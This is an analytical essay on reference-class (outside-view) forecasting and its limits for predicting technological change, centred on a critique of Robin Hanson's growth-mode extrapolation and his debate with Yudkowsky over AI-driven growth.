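# Can the outside view yield specific, testable predictions about technological change?

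## Outside views, inside views and what makes a prediction testable

A forecaster who takes the outside view ignores most of what is particular about a case and forecasts from how similar past cases turned out. Forecasters call those past cases a reference class, and they call the frequency of an outcome within that class its base rate. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the case's own parts and plans and the causes that seem to be at work in it.

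Psychologists introduced the distinction between inside and outside views in the 1970s, with ordinary projects and deadlines in mind. Other writers have since applied it to larger matters, including world economic growth and the pace of technological change. On that scale, the outside view yields broad statements: growth has sped up before and will speed up again, or a new technology will take decades to spread. It is hard to imagine an event that would refute either. Can forecasters turn such statements into predictions about particular outcomes that could prove false, and how much do they need to know about mechanisms to do so?

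### Curricula, theses and railways

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that their forecasts are too optimistic because they anchor them on plans and scenarios. Its example, reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, is the usual introduction to the subject. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how many months the team still needed to complete a draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how long other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had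 taken seven to ten years, and rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

So the expert's memory implied a 40% chance of no curriculum and a 60% chance of one in seven to ten years. (Kahneman and Lovallo rounded the first number up to "an even chance of failure".) The expert had known this record but, like everybody else, had still written down a number of months. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

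It is a good story but weak evidence, because it rests on one project and one man's recollection of some others. In a later retelling in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman conceded that the informal survey fell short of scientific standards, but said it gave a reasonable "baseline prediction", which is the prediction one makes about a case knowing only its category.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will run to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students near the end of their honours theses when they would submit. The 33 students with a known completion date had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% of the students met their own best estimate, and only 48.7% finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly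 as it possibly could. When other students thought aloud while making a prediction, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task and 7% were about past experience.

Buehler and colleagues then tried to induce an outside view. They gave 123 students a computer assignment of about an hour, due in one or two weeks. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work, which made almost no difference. A third group also had to connect that record with the new assignment by writing down when they would finish if they kept to their usual habit, along with a plausible story of how that would happen. The bias vanished in the third group, which predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, while the control group predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. In the third group 60% finished on time, compared with 29.3% in the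 control group.

The students' individual predictions were no more accurate, though. They missed by 1.9 days on average, against 1.8 in the control group, and now guessed too late about as often as too early. A bare base rate would not have worked well either, because the students remembered usually finishing about one day before a deadline but finished this assignment nearly three days before the one-week deadline and nearly five before the two-week deadline. Connecting the task to their past record removed the students' shared optimism but did not help predict which of them would finish early and which late. A question about one particular technology is rather more like predicting when one student will finish than like correcting a bias the whole group shares.

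Reference classes have had their best-known practical success in construction. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reported that transport projects overran their cost forecasts, in constant prices, by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads. Forecasts had not improved in the 70 years for which he had cost data. He took this as a sign of bias, because errors from poor data or poor models should scatter around zero and shrink as the models improve. He blamed both optimism and planners who deliberately skew their forecasts to get projects approved.

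His remedy has three steps. The forecaster first picks a class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, then works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and finally places the new project in that distribution. In practice, this pulls the planners' estimate toward the class average and widens their range toward that of the class. The British Treasury and Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, and *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) sets out the same three steps for use there.

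Testing the method's accuracy would require comparing the adjusted estimates with what later projects actually cost; adoption by governments is not such a test. Flyvbjerg also named two limits that apply directly to technology. A forecast from precedent may miss an outcome that has no precedent, and a suitable class is harder to find when the project involves "new and unfamiliar technologies". He did not think this mattered much for his purposes, because most projects are new only to the people building them.

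Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already extended the idea to technology as a whole. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (2005) quoted a passage in which Kahneman and Lovallo call it obvious that the outside view gives the more realistic estimate when people apply both methods with equal skill. He then asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the particular process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. He did not answer the question, and he named no class of innovations and no durations.

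### One case, many classes

To answer Hanson, one has to decide which innovations are similar, and there is usually more than one defensible choice. For example, a road budgeted at £100 million, half of it in a tunnel, would end up costing about £120 million by Flyvbjerg's averages if it counts as a road, and about £134 million if it counts as a tunnel. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes with different base rates, so its probability depends on which class is used.

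*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". It separates a metaphysical version, which troubles theories that claim each event has one true probability, from an epistemic version, which concerns how to choose the class. That conclusion may be right, but anyone who wants a number for the road still has to choose a reference class.

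In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), Roth and Tolbert argue that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem when a forecaster makes many predictions at once, but cannot resolve it for an individual case. A transport ministry with hundreds of roads makes enough predictions to benefit from these tools, but someone forecasting the next large change in the growth of the world economy has only one case.

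Luke Muehlhauser, in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), suggests that an outside view works best when the cases in the reference class share a causal structure with the thing to be predicted. This seems right, but judging whether cases share a causal structure requires some knowledge of what causes what. The forecaster therefore uses a little of the inside view in choosing the reference class, before counting any cases.

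The term "outside view" has also become loose. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complained that people now use it when they extend a trend, defer to experts or markets, average several methods by feel, correct for a bias they suspect in themselves, or distrust a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. His main complaint was that reference class forecasting earned the good results, but the other methods get its reputation by using the same name. He wanted people to drop both "outside view" and "inside view" and say which method they were using. Some who replied had rarely seen this confusion and saw no need to ban the terms. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* mentions the proposal and lists further senses, such as a first-person versus a third-person perspective.

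Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, replied to Kokotajlo that if the new case differs from the members of the reference class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should call it one. A railway built next year would easily pass this test, but an economy that runs on an unprecedented technology may well fail it.

Muehlhauser advised using several outside views instead of speaking of "the" outside view. He calls it "reference class tennis" when each side of an argument insists on its favourite class, and he recommends weighting the classes by relevance and combining them. In his example, most people choosing a restaurant in a strange city combine several rough outside views without much thought, such as online reviews, a friend's opinion and their usual taste in cuisines. The next step is to adjust the forecast using an inside view.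 A diner who has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet should revise the forecast whatever the reviews say, because the diner knows how the fruit affects taste.

He says "combination" rather than "averaging" for a technical reason, explained in the discussion under his post. Standard Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one model is correct and assigns each a probability of being that one. In a 2011 paper, Monteith and colleagues instead spread the probability over mixtures of models and got better results in their tests. For a one-off event, with no set of similar forecasts to fit the weights to, the forecaster has to choose them by judgment, so two people can combine the same five classes and reach very different predictions.

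Muehlhauser also gives an example from technology, the speed at which a processor executes a single stream of instructions. That speed had risen at a regular pace for decades, through several changes in the underlying hardware, so an outside view would have projected more of the same. Physical reasoning about energy use and heat suggested that the trend would run into trouble around 2005. The steady rise ended in 2004, so the inside view appears to have been clearly more accurate in this case.

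A commenter asked whether anybody had said so beforehand, and someone who had been researching the matter for Muehlhauser later replied. The semiconductor industry had warned in its published roadmaps that progress might stall between 2003 and 2005, but the researcher had found nobody who predicted that it would. The roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 still listed processor frequencies that proved far too high, and the industry didn't cut them until the 2007 edition. It described those figures as targets, not predictions. We therefore can't say who got it right, because a warning that something might happen is compatible with any outcome, and a missed target is not a failed forecast.

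### What a prediction needs before anyone can score it

A testable prediction specifies in advance a measurable outcome, a date, a probability (or a range with a probability attached), and a rule for deciding what happened.

If someone predicts that household robots, like earlier appliances, will take decades to spread, nobody can say in 2035 whether they were right. A testable version would be "The national statistics office's household survey for 2035 will report that fewer than 10% of households own a robot; probability 80%." Most of the effort in writing this kind of forecast goes into the rules for settling it, such as whether a robotic vacuum cleaner counts and what happens if the office drops the question from its survey. A forecaster who leaves these points open can decide them later in the forecast's favour, perhaps without noticing.

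The forecaster also has to settle all this before the outcome is known. When the wait is too long, forecasters usually run a backtest instead. They apply the method to older data, leave out the later data, and then score the predictions against what happened. A backtest is quicker but less convincing, because whoever designed the method generally knew the outcome already.

Two scoring rules are standard for events that either happen or do not:

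- The Brier score is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; lower is better.
- The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened; higher is better.

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The rules differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens. With base-2 logarithms, two forecasters can be compared in bits, and one who gave the actual outcome twice the probability the other did gains one bit of evidence over the other.

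A single result cannot refute an 80% forecast, because such forecasts should fail one time in five. It can be evidence for one forecaster over another who gave a different probability. Many forecasts are needed to check whether someone's 80% forecasts come true about 80% of the time, and long-run predictions about technology are few and slow to resolve.

### From a growth path to a particular outcome

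Broad reference classes cause a further difficulty, even when a prediction is perfectly worded. Hanson's history of growth modes, long periods in which the economy grew at a roughly constant exponential rate, might give a probability that a faster period will begin by some date. A forecaster still has to work out what that implies for the interesting questions, such as what people will build, what it will cost and who will use it.

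Let $G_1, G_2, \ldots$ be the broad paths that growth might take, defined so that exactly one of them will occur, and let $E$ be the particular outcome. Then

$$P(E)=\sum_k P(E\mid G_k)\,P(G_k).$$

At best, the reference class supplies the probability of each path, $P(G_k)$, but not the probability of the outcome given that path, $P(E\mid G_k)$. These conditional probabilities are the linking assumptions, which are claims about how a particular outcome depends on the broad quantity that the class is used to forecast.

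An invented example shows how much they matter. Say the class gives a 20% chance that the world economy moves to a much faster rate of growth within 25 years, and say everyone agrees on that figure. Let $E$ be the tripling of world electricity output over the same period. If the transition comes, one forecaster gives $E$ a probability of 0.9, expecting the new industries to be hungry for power, and another gives it 0.3, expecting very efficient machines. If no transition comes, the first says 0.3, because cars and heating are going electric anyway, and the second says 0.05. Their forecasts are

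$$0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.3=0.42 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times 0.3+0.8\times 0.05=0.10.$$

The two forecasters took the same number from the same reference class but ended at 42% and 10%, so the whole gap comes from the links. Of those 32 percentage points, 20 come from the path on which nothing unusual happens, because that path carries four-fifths of the weight. Considering only the dramatic path would therefore miss most of the disagreement.

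In this example, doubt about the reference class itself matters less than the dispute about electricity. With the conditional probabilities set halfway between the two forecasters' values (0.6 with a transition, 0.175 without), tripling the chance of a transition from 10% to 30% raises the forecast for $E$ from about 22% to about 30%. In general, a change in the probability of a transition changes $P(E)$ by that amount multiplied by the difference between the two conditional probabilities. If that difference is zero, the outside view contributes nothing to the forecast, however good its data.

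The same links affect what anyone could learn from the result. Suppose output triples. The optimist about electricity, who gave this a 42% chance, scores about two bits better than the pessimist, who gave it 10%, but only because they disagreed about electricity, not growth. Both had put the probability of a transition at 20%, and by Bayes' rule the pessimist should now raise it to 60% and the optimist to 43%. A third person, who thought tripling had a 30% chance with or without a transition, should stay at 20%. If output fails to triple, anyone attached to the growth story can keep most of it by giving up one of the links.

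Linking assumptions can come from only a few places. One is a second reference class, of what happened to similar outcomes in earlier transitions. For electricity that class is empty, because there was no electricity industry when people took up farming or when factories first appeared. Another is knowledge of mechanisms, in this case how much electricity machines use and what power stations cost, but that is the inside view again. Or the forecaster can choose an $E$ so close to the quantity in the original reference class that the link is trivial, for instance that world output will double within some two-year period before 2050. Such a forecast needs hardly any mechanism and can certainly fail, but it doesn't predict anything about a particular technology.

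## Hanson's growth modes: from past accelerations to the next one

Robin Hanson made a forecast about world output only. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) wrote that the world economy might move "within the next 50 years or so" to a faster mode of growth. Its doubling time, the time output takes to double, would be between one month and four years, compared with the 15 years he gave for the world economy at the time.

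He got this from the record of earlier accelerations, with hardly any theory of what causes growth. The reference class contains only two accelerations in two million years, or three if one also counts the step from animal evolution to human hunters. Hanson (1998) set out the reasoning in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* and kept revising it until the end of 2000. The May 2000 version gives the full calculation.

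### World product since two million BC

World product is the world's total economic output in a year. Nobody has direct figures for more than the last century or two, so Hanson relied on a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, which Equitable Growth reprinted in 2014, DeLong combined estimates of population with "largely-Malthusian" estimates of income. Malthusian estimates assume that extra output soon feeds more people instead of making anyone richer, so income per person stays near subsistence. For most of its length, the series therefore reflects little more than population. Hanson measures world product in the number of people it could support at subsistence.

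DeLong found that population estimates mostly agree, except around 5000 BC, where one authority differs from the rest by a factor of about eight. This disagreement matters because Hanson's fits date the takeover by farming to between 4900 and 4700 BC. A factor of eight is about three doublings, and a whole era in Hanson's theory has only seven to nine.

The evidence for the prehistoric end is thinner still. Hanson replaced some forty-year-old guesses with two newer figures, about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. With about four million people in 10,000 BC, that makes between eight and nine doublings in two million years, or one every 230,000 years. The researchers who inferred the first figure from genetic evidence had said only that they could not reject exponential growth. Three points this far apart would look much the same if the population had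 stagnated for half the time and crashed twice.

Somewhat arbitrarily, by his own account, DeLong added a further fourfold increase in output per person since 1800 to allow for goods that nobody could buy before. This adjustment accounts for two of the nine or ten doublings that Hanson attributes to the industrial era.

### Two curves through 54 points

To identify the growth modes, Hanson first fitted the 54 data points with a plain sum of exponentials, one for each mode. In such a sum, a fast-growing term is negligible for a long time, then overtakes the others and largely determines the overall growth rate. Four terms fitted well, with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for a single hyperbolic curve. But one term, with a doubling time of 58 years, was hard to interpret, and Hanson labelled it "??". It seemed to be needed only because the industrial revolution was more gradual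 than a sum of three terms allows.

So he replaced the sum with a formula that lets each transition be sharp or gradual:

$$C(x,y,a)=\left(x^{a}+y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

Here $x$ is the contribution of the old mode, $y$ is that of the new one, and $a$ controls how they combine. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, as the percentage by which the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. In this formula it equals $1/(1-a)$ when $a$ is below 1. At $a=1$ the inputs are perfect substitutes and the formula is the plain sum again. Below 1, more of one input makes the other more valuable, and the transition is gradual. Above 1, the elasticity loses its usual meaning, but the formula is still usable. As $a$ grows, the result approaches the larger of $x$ and $y$,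 so the economy switches abruptly.

Three modes combined in this way gave an average error of 1.7%. For comparison, Hanson added a fourth row to his table that shows the growth of the largest animal brains over the last 550 million years, rather than the growth of an economy. The speed-ups are ratios of the doubling times.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
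|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 (brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | more than 9.2 so far |

The estimate of $a$ was 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. Hanson found this plausible because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and farms in turn used industrial technology.

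The last row looks like a misprint. Hal Finney, a reader on the mailing list, at first took it for one when he saw that industry would begin to dominate only in 2019 (the date in an earlier draft). It follows from the formula. The growth rate of the combined economy is a weighted average of the two modes' rates,

$$g=\frac{x^{a}g_x+y^{a}g_y}{x^{a}+y^{a}},$$

and the weight on industry relative to farming is $(y/x)^a$. With $a$ as low as 0.094, that ratio doubles only about every 67 years, although industry's own term doubles every 6.3. The weights become equal in 2020. World output should then double about every 14 years in 2000, every 12 or 13 years in 2020 and every 11 years in 2050, on its way down to 6.3.

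This claim is testable, and so far it has failed, because growth slowed in the decades when Hanson's preferred curve has it speeding up. *Hyperbolic growth*, which lists how long each doubling of world output took, gives 15 years for the one that ended in 1975, 20 years for the next, and more than 20 since. Those figures leave out DeLong's allowance for new goods. Adding it at its average pace since 1800 would shorten a 20-year doubling to about 17 years, which is still much too slow for the curve.

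Hanson ran his own backtest by refitting both curves to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much world product would grow by 2000. It actually grew by a factor of 37. The sum of exponentials came close, at 35, but the CES curve gave only 22 because it put the takeover by industry at about 2060. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. But the data up to 1900 already included the industrial era's acceleration, so the backtest only shows how well the curves extend a growth mode that has already begun. It doesn't test the paper's more interesting forecast, which is about a mode that hasn't started yet.

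### From three speed-ups to a fourth

To get that forecast, Hanson assumed that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones in how much growth speeds up and how many times the economy doubles first. Dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years by the three past speed-ups gives new doubling times of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

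Hanson's forecast is much less precise than it looks. He assumes that all the speed-ups are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. On that assumption, the chance that a fourth draw falls between the lowest and highest of the first three is one half, whatever the distribution. Leaving out the growth of animal brains reduces the draws to two and the chance to one third. Neither figure accounts for errors in the data or the possibility that no further mode exists.

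An error in the industrial doubling time also affects the forecast twice, because that figure is the starting point and is also used to calculate the latest speed-up. If the next speed-up is by the same factor as the last, the new doubling time is the industrial figure squared and divided by farming's 909 years. An industrial doubling time of 6.3 years gives 16 days, the 15 years Hanson reported for the present economy gives three months, and 20 years gives more than five months.

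The choice of curve matters even more. The same division applied to the sum of four exponentials gives a next doubling time of about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, depending on which past speed-up we assume the next one will match. The CES curve has the same number of free parameters and a total squared error only 8.5% smaller, so the data give little reason to prefer a forecast of a two-week doubling time to one of four years.

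To date the next mode, Hanson counted doublings. World product doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming, and it had already doubled more than 9.2 times under industry. On that count, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Only the evolution of animal brains, with 16 doublings, gives a future date, 2072. Hanson also counted how often a mode's own term doubles after that mode takes over. With a 2020 start and 6.3 years per doubling, this count gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. A forecast of "within the next century" therefore depends either on the evolution of animal brains or on a start date and a doubling time that the economy has not matched.

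To explain why each growth mode might last a similar number of doublings, Hanson suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or that the chances of discovering one grow with the size of the economy. Either mechanism would tie transitions to scale, but neither explains why the thresholds should be evenly spaced. *A note on historical economic growth*, which is broadly sympathetic to Hanson's extrapolation, concedes that there are no very strong reasons to expect the modes to follow any particular pattern.

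One can run a harsher backtest by hand, applying the method as a farmer who knew only the two earlier speed-ups (152 and 246). Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each gives an expected new doubling time of four to six years. The fastest doubling that followed took about 15 years. If farming lasted for 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, the next speed-up would come in roughly the year 3200. The method would have correctly predicted a huge acceleration, but overstated its speed by a factor of about three and dated it more than a thousand years too late.

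Hanson's third inference from the record is about how sudden the next transition would be. If it has the same $a$ as the industrial one, the relative weight of the new mode doubles in about 24 weeks instead of 67 years. Hanson described a year-by-year scenario in a 2004 essay, which Finney forwarded to another mailing list (Finney, 2004, *Robin Hanson*). In it, annual world growth rises from 6% in 2040 to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. A transition as sharp as the one to farming would be even faster.

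### How the forecast moved

In March 2000 Hanson announced a revision of his paper to the first list (Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*), and the December 2000 revision changed the wording again. He restated the forecast in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, in *Economics Of The Singularity*, and later in a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* also quotes an early version, a median prediction from the 1998 draft of the growth paper.

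| Statement | When | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, June 1998 | within 50 years or so | one month to four years |
| Hanson, citing the 1998 draft | median around 2025 | one to two years |
| Hanson, March 2000 | within the next century | weeks |
| Hanson, December 2000 | within the next century | days |
| Finney, reposting Hanson's 2004 essay | within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | overdue, or by about 2075 | a week to a month |
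| *Testing My Growth Model* | within a century or so | a month or less |

Hanson's forecast changed most between 1998 and March 2000, when it went from years to weeks, in all likelihood because he changed the formula. The 1998 range of one month to four years looks very much like the output of a plain sum of exponentials, while the March abstract describes farming as substituting for hunting and industry as complementing farming, which is the language of the CES curve. New evidence does not seem to have caused the change, since Hanson explained in a follow-up message to the list that he replaced the prehistoric population figures only in April 2000, after the forecast had already fallen to weeks.

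Hanson's wording also became less confident. In March 2000 he wrote that "we should expect" the transition, in April that "we are likely to see" it, and in December that the history "weakly suggests" that it "might" come. So his claim about speed became more extreme while his claim that the transition would happen became weaker. He gave no probability in any version, so a reader who wants to score his prediction has to decide which version he meant.

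Hanson's 2008 figures are inconsistent. He said that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold from a doubling time of 15 years, and that the economy would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But speeding up a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. He was probably still using the CES figure of 6.3 years, which gives nine days to five weeks and is close to what he wrote, though he gave the magazine's readers only the 15-year figure.

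The doubling times in the table range from seven days to four years, a factor of about 200. Hanson's own statements about the next mode therefore differ by roughly as much as the growth rates of hunting and farming did.

His dates vary in the same way. In June 1998, the month of his 50-year forecast, he also published *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which uses a different method and models growth through the supply and demand for investment. Historical trends in that model suggested fast growth in "roughly another century and a half", unless some technology raised the return on investment very sharply. Hanson thought such a technology unlikely, because the world economy takes a long time to absorb even one as broad as the computer. When Finney reposted the 2004 essay, he asked how Hanson could reconcile that conclusion with a forecast of an economy that doubles every week or two.

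### Where the technology and the wages come from

Even if one accepts the growth series entirely, it yields only the next mode's speed, rough date and suddenness. It doesn't show which technology will bring that mode, who will gain from it or what will happen to wages. Hanson has made many claims about all three, but he bases them on economic theory.

In the 2004 essay and in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson begins by ruling out some candidates for the next growth mode. He argues that making something cheaper cannot transform the whole economy if people spend little on it. That excludes space colonies, new energy sources and even radical nanotechnology, which would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing. Labour takes around 70% of world income, so he looks for machines that can replace it. The argument is reasonable, but it does poorly in the one case where we can test it. An economist in 1700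 looking for the largest cost would probably have picked farming, but the next growth mode came from sectors that were then small.

Hanson also used the outside view to look for the technology behind a new growth mode. If a new mode is a fast-growing sector that eventually takes over the economy, it should exist in small quantities long beforehand, already growing at its later speed. For example, the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. This made him suspect that networks of specialists set industry apart. For the next mode he pointed to computer hardware, which doubled every one to two years. That rate would fit his 1998 forecast, but an economy that doubles every two weeks would need a precursor that grows at least 25 times faster than hardware did, and he named none.

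The formal model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts from a standard production function,

$$Y=A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma},$$

where $Y$ is output, $A$ the general level of technology, $L$ labour, $M$ ordinary computers and $K$ all other capital. Labour can be human or machine. While machines that can replace people cost too much, all labour is human and grows only with the population. Once they become cheap enough, firms buy as many as they can use, and the exponent on labour effectively moves over to computers. Steady growth is then

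$$g=\frac{g_A+\tilde\alpha\,g_H+\tilde\gamma\,d}{1-\beta-\tilde\gamma},$$

with $g_A$ the growth of technology, $g_H$ the growth of population and $d$ the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.02$, lets technology grow by 1% and population by 1.5% a year, and has computer prices halve every two years, so that $d$ is about 0.35. Before the change $\tilde\alpha=0.25$ and $\tilde\gamma=0.02$, and growth is 4.3% a year. Afterwards $\tilde\alpha=0$ and $\tilde\gamma=0.27$, and growth is 45% a year, a doubling time of 18 months.

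In the same model, wages fall about as fast as computer prices, because a human worker can earn no more than a machine that does the same job. People could still become richer if they own a fixed share of the capital. If customers insist on human service for some jobs, so that $\tilde\alpha$ falls only to 0.05, wages rise with output again and the economy doubles every 27 months.

So the theory gives a doubling time of 18 months, while the growth record gives about two weeks. When Hanson wrote the model, the two methods agreed, and he cited the 1998 projection of a one- to two-year doubling time as a reason not to dismiss his result. His later revision of the projection ended that agreement. He could reply, correctly, that he had chosen conservative parameters. If technology improves with production experience, lowering $\tilde\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.24 removes steady growth from the model,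 and growth then accelerates without end. But a theory that allows anything from an 18-month doubling time to endless acceleration does little to confirm a forecast of two weeks.

Hanson's favourite candidate for these machines was brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. In 2004 he thought this would probably succeed within about half a century, and he expected ordinary AI software to take perhaps centuries. In IEEE Spectrum he argued that if emulation worked, owners of land and of firms that make machines would get rich about as fast as the economy grew. Investors would copy the few most productive minds many times, and because copies would be cheap, competition would push the copies' wages down to the cost of running them.

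His book *The Age of Em* extends this to everyday life. Most emulations ("ems") run much faster than people, crowd into a few hot, dense cities, and work nearly all the time for near-subsistence wages. Many are temporary copies that their users delete after a short task. Only a few of the book's predictions come from the growth record, including an economic doubling time of less than a month. The rest depend on ordinary economics and the assumption that emulations arrive first. In the terms of the earlier formula, the growth record supports at best $P(G_k)$, and nearly everything readers remember from the book belongs to $P(E\mid G_k)$.

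### Tests, past and future

*Testing My Growth Model* tests Hanson's model against prehistory. If hunting was one long mode and growth sped up toward farming as smoothly as it later did toward industry, growth should have accelerated gradually from about 100,000 years ago to about 5,000 years ago. But many archaeologists had described a revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. Hanson quoted a news report of finds that favoured the gradual view. According to the report, hunters had used stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than anyone had thought, and people at a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan had left objects typical of much later sites. He concluded that the results "seem to support my model".

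The tool finds support Hanson's account of growth modes a little. They date the first known use of certain tools, and we can infer almost nothing from that about how fast a population or its output was growing. One reader pointed out that the case for a revolution had rested more on cave paintings, sculptures and burials than on stone tools. Another wished that Hanson would declare his tests before seeing the data. A gradual record would also fit many rival theories, including a single smoothly accelerating curve, so it provides hardly any evidence for growth modes in particular.

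Another commenter complained that "within a century or so" is "not much of a prediction", because Hanson would count as right even if growth took off in 2130, when most of his readers would be dead. This commenter preferred the machine-intelligence paper for its closer date, "around 2025". No economy that doubles every one to two years has appeared. This is only a mild miss, because Hanson gave 2025 as a median with large uncertainties, which left about half the probability for later dates.

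We can say fairly exactly what would count against the remaining forecasts. A doubling time of four years means growth of 19% a year. If world product has not grown that fast in any year by about 2050, the June 1998 statement has failed. If the economy is then still doubling only every 20 years or so, the CES curve has failed too, since it requires a doubling time of about 11 years by that date even without a new mode. The later statements run to about 2100. Growth that never reached 19% in any year by then would count against them. So would a climb from 3% to 20% over fifty years, because Hanson predicted a change within about five. A jump to a two-year doubling time would make Hanson right about a faster mode, but the speed-up would be about tenfold, far below the factors of 144 to 246 on which he based his numerical forecast.

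Without a probability, it is harder to say how much a failure would count against Hanson's view. Suppose, for illustration, that his view gives a 60% chance of a transition by 2100 and a sceptic gives 5%. Hanson would gain 3.6 bits over the sceptic if the transition came by then, but the sceptic would gain only 1.2 bits if it didn't. Hanson could also still point to his sample date of 2120, or to 2162 from the plain sum of exponentials.

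The current argument about AI and growth won't settle the matter soon either. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) called growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and offered 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They still described themselves as extremely bullish on AI's capabilities, and they declined to argue about the economy of 2080 or 2100. Most of Hanson's dates fall between their horizon and those years, so both forecasts could turn out to be right.

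## The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute and how its predictions turned out

Yudkowsky distrusted Hanson's forecast because he did not believe that growth data from farming and industrial economies, however accurate, could yield numbers for machines that improve themselves. The two argued about this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and Yudkowsky took it up again in 2010 on Less Wrong, a forum about rationality.

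Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. Yudkowsky expected what he called a "FOOM", in which one AI redesigns itself and, within weeks or hours rather than years, becomes far more capable than anything around it. Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy. He put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

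### One more ball from the same barrel

In June 2008 Hanson presented his growth modes on the blog as an outside view, and told readers to "expect to hear excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception. Yudkowsky answered the next day with *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue in which Plato argues, as in the *Phaedo*, that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must come from death and our souls must survive in Hades. When his opponent Phaecrinon objects that death is unlike sleep, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view and compares him to a software manager who insists his project is special.

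Phaecrinon then asks why life should resemble sleep rather than a candle, which does not relight after it burns out. If two people each find their own reference class self-evident, he says, they have no way to settle the matter, whereas people who disagree about inner workings at least make claims that observation could test. Yudkowsky gives the last word to Plato, who suggests that the people arguing about inner workings might only agree on something foolish, and that either of the conflicting outside views would have been more reliable. This is a good reply, and answering it would require a record of past forecasts.

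In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky was more exact about when the outside view works. His example is a student who planned to finish each of the last three assignments about ten days early but finished each only one or two days early. We can confidently predict that the student will finish the next assignment one or two days early too, because it is another ball drawn from "the same barrel". The past assignments are as similar to the new one as they are to each other, and roughly the same forces produced them all. Yudkowsky later put this test of similarity to Kokotajlo.

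Hanson's growth modes pass this test if we look only at the numbers, since speed-ups of 144 to 246 times are fairly close together. But Yudkowsky was asking about causes, and the causes of larger animal brains, farming and steam power have very little in common.

Yudkowsky found Hanson's extrapolation interesting but wasn't convinced by it. He objected more strongly to the advice to distrust any urge to adjust the estimate. He argued that psychologists had shown that adjusting for special circumstances makes forecasts worse when people predict when they will finish homework or Christmas shopping, but nobody had shown this for changes in the growth of the world economy. A commenter replied that the evidence went well beyond homework, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at predicting political events. Yudkowsky, who had not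 read Tetlock's book, said he would be suspicious of any model built after the events.

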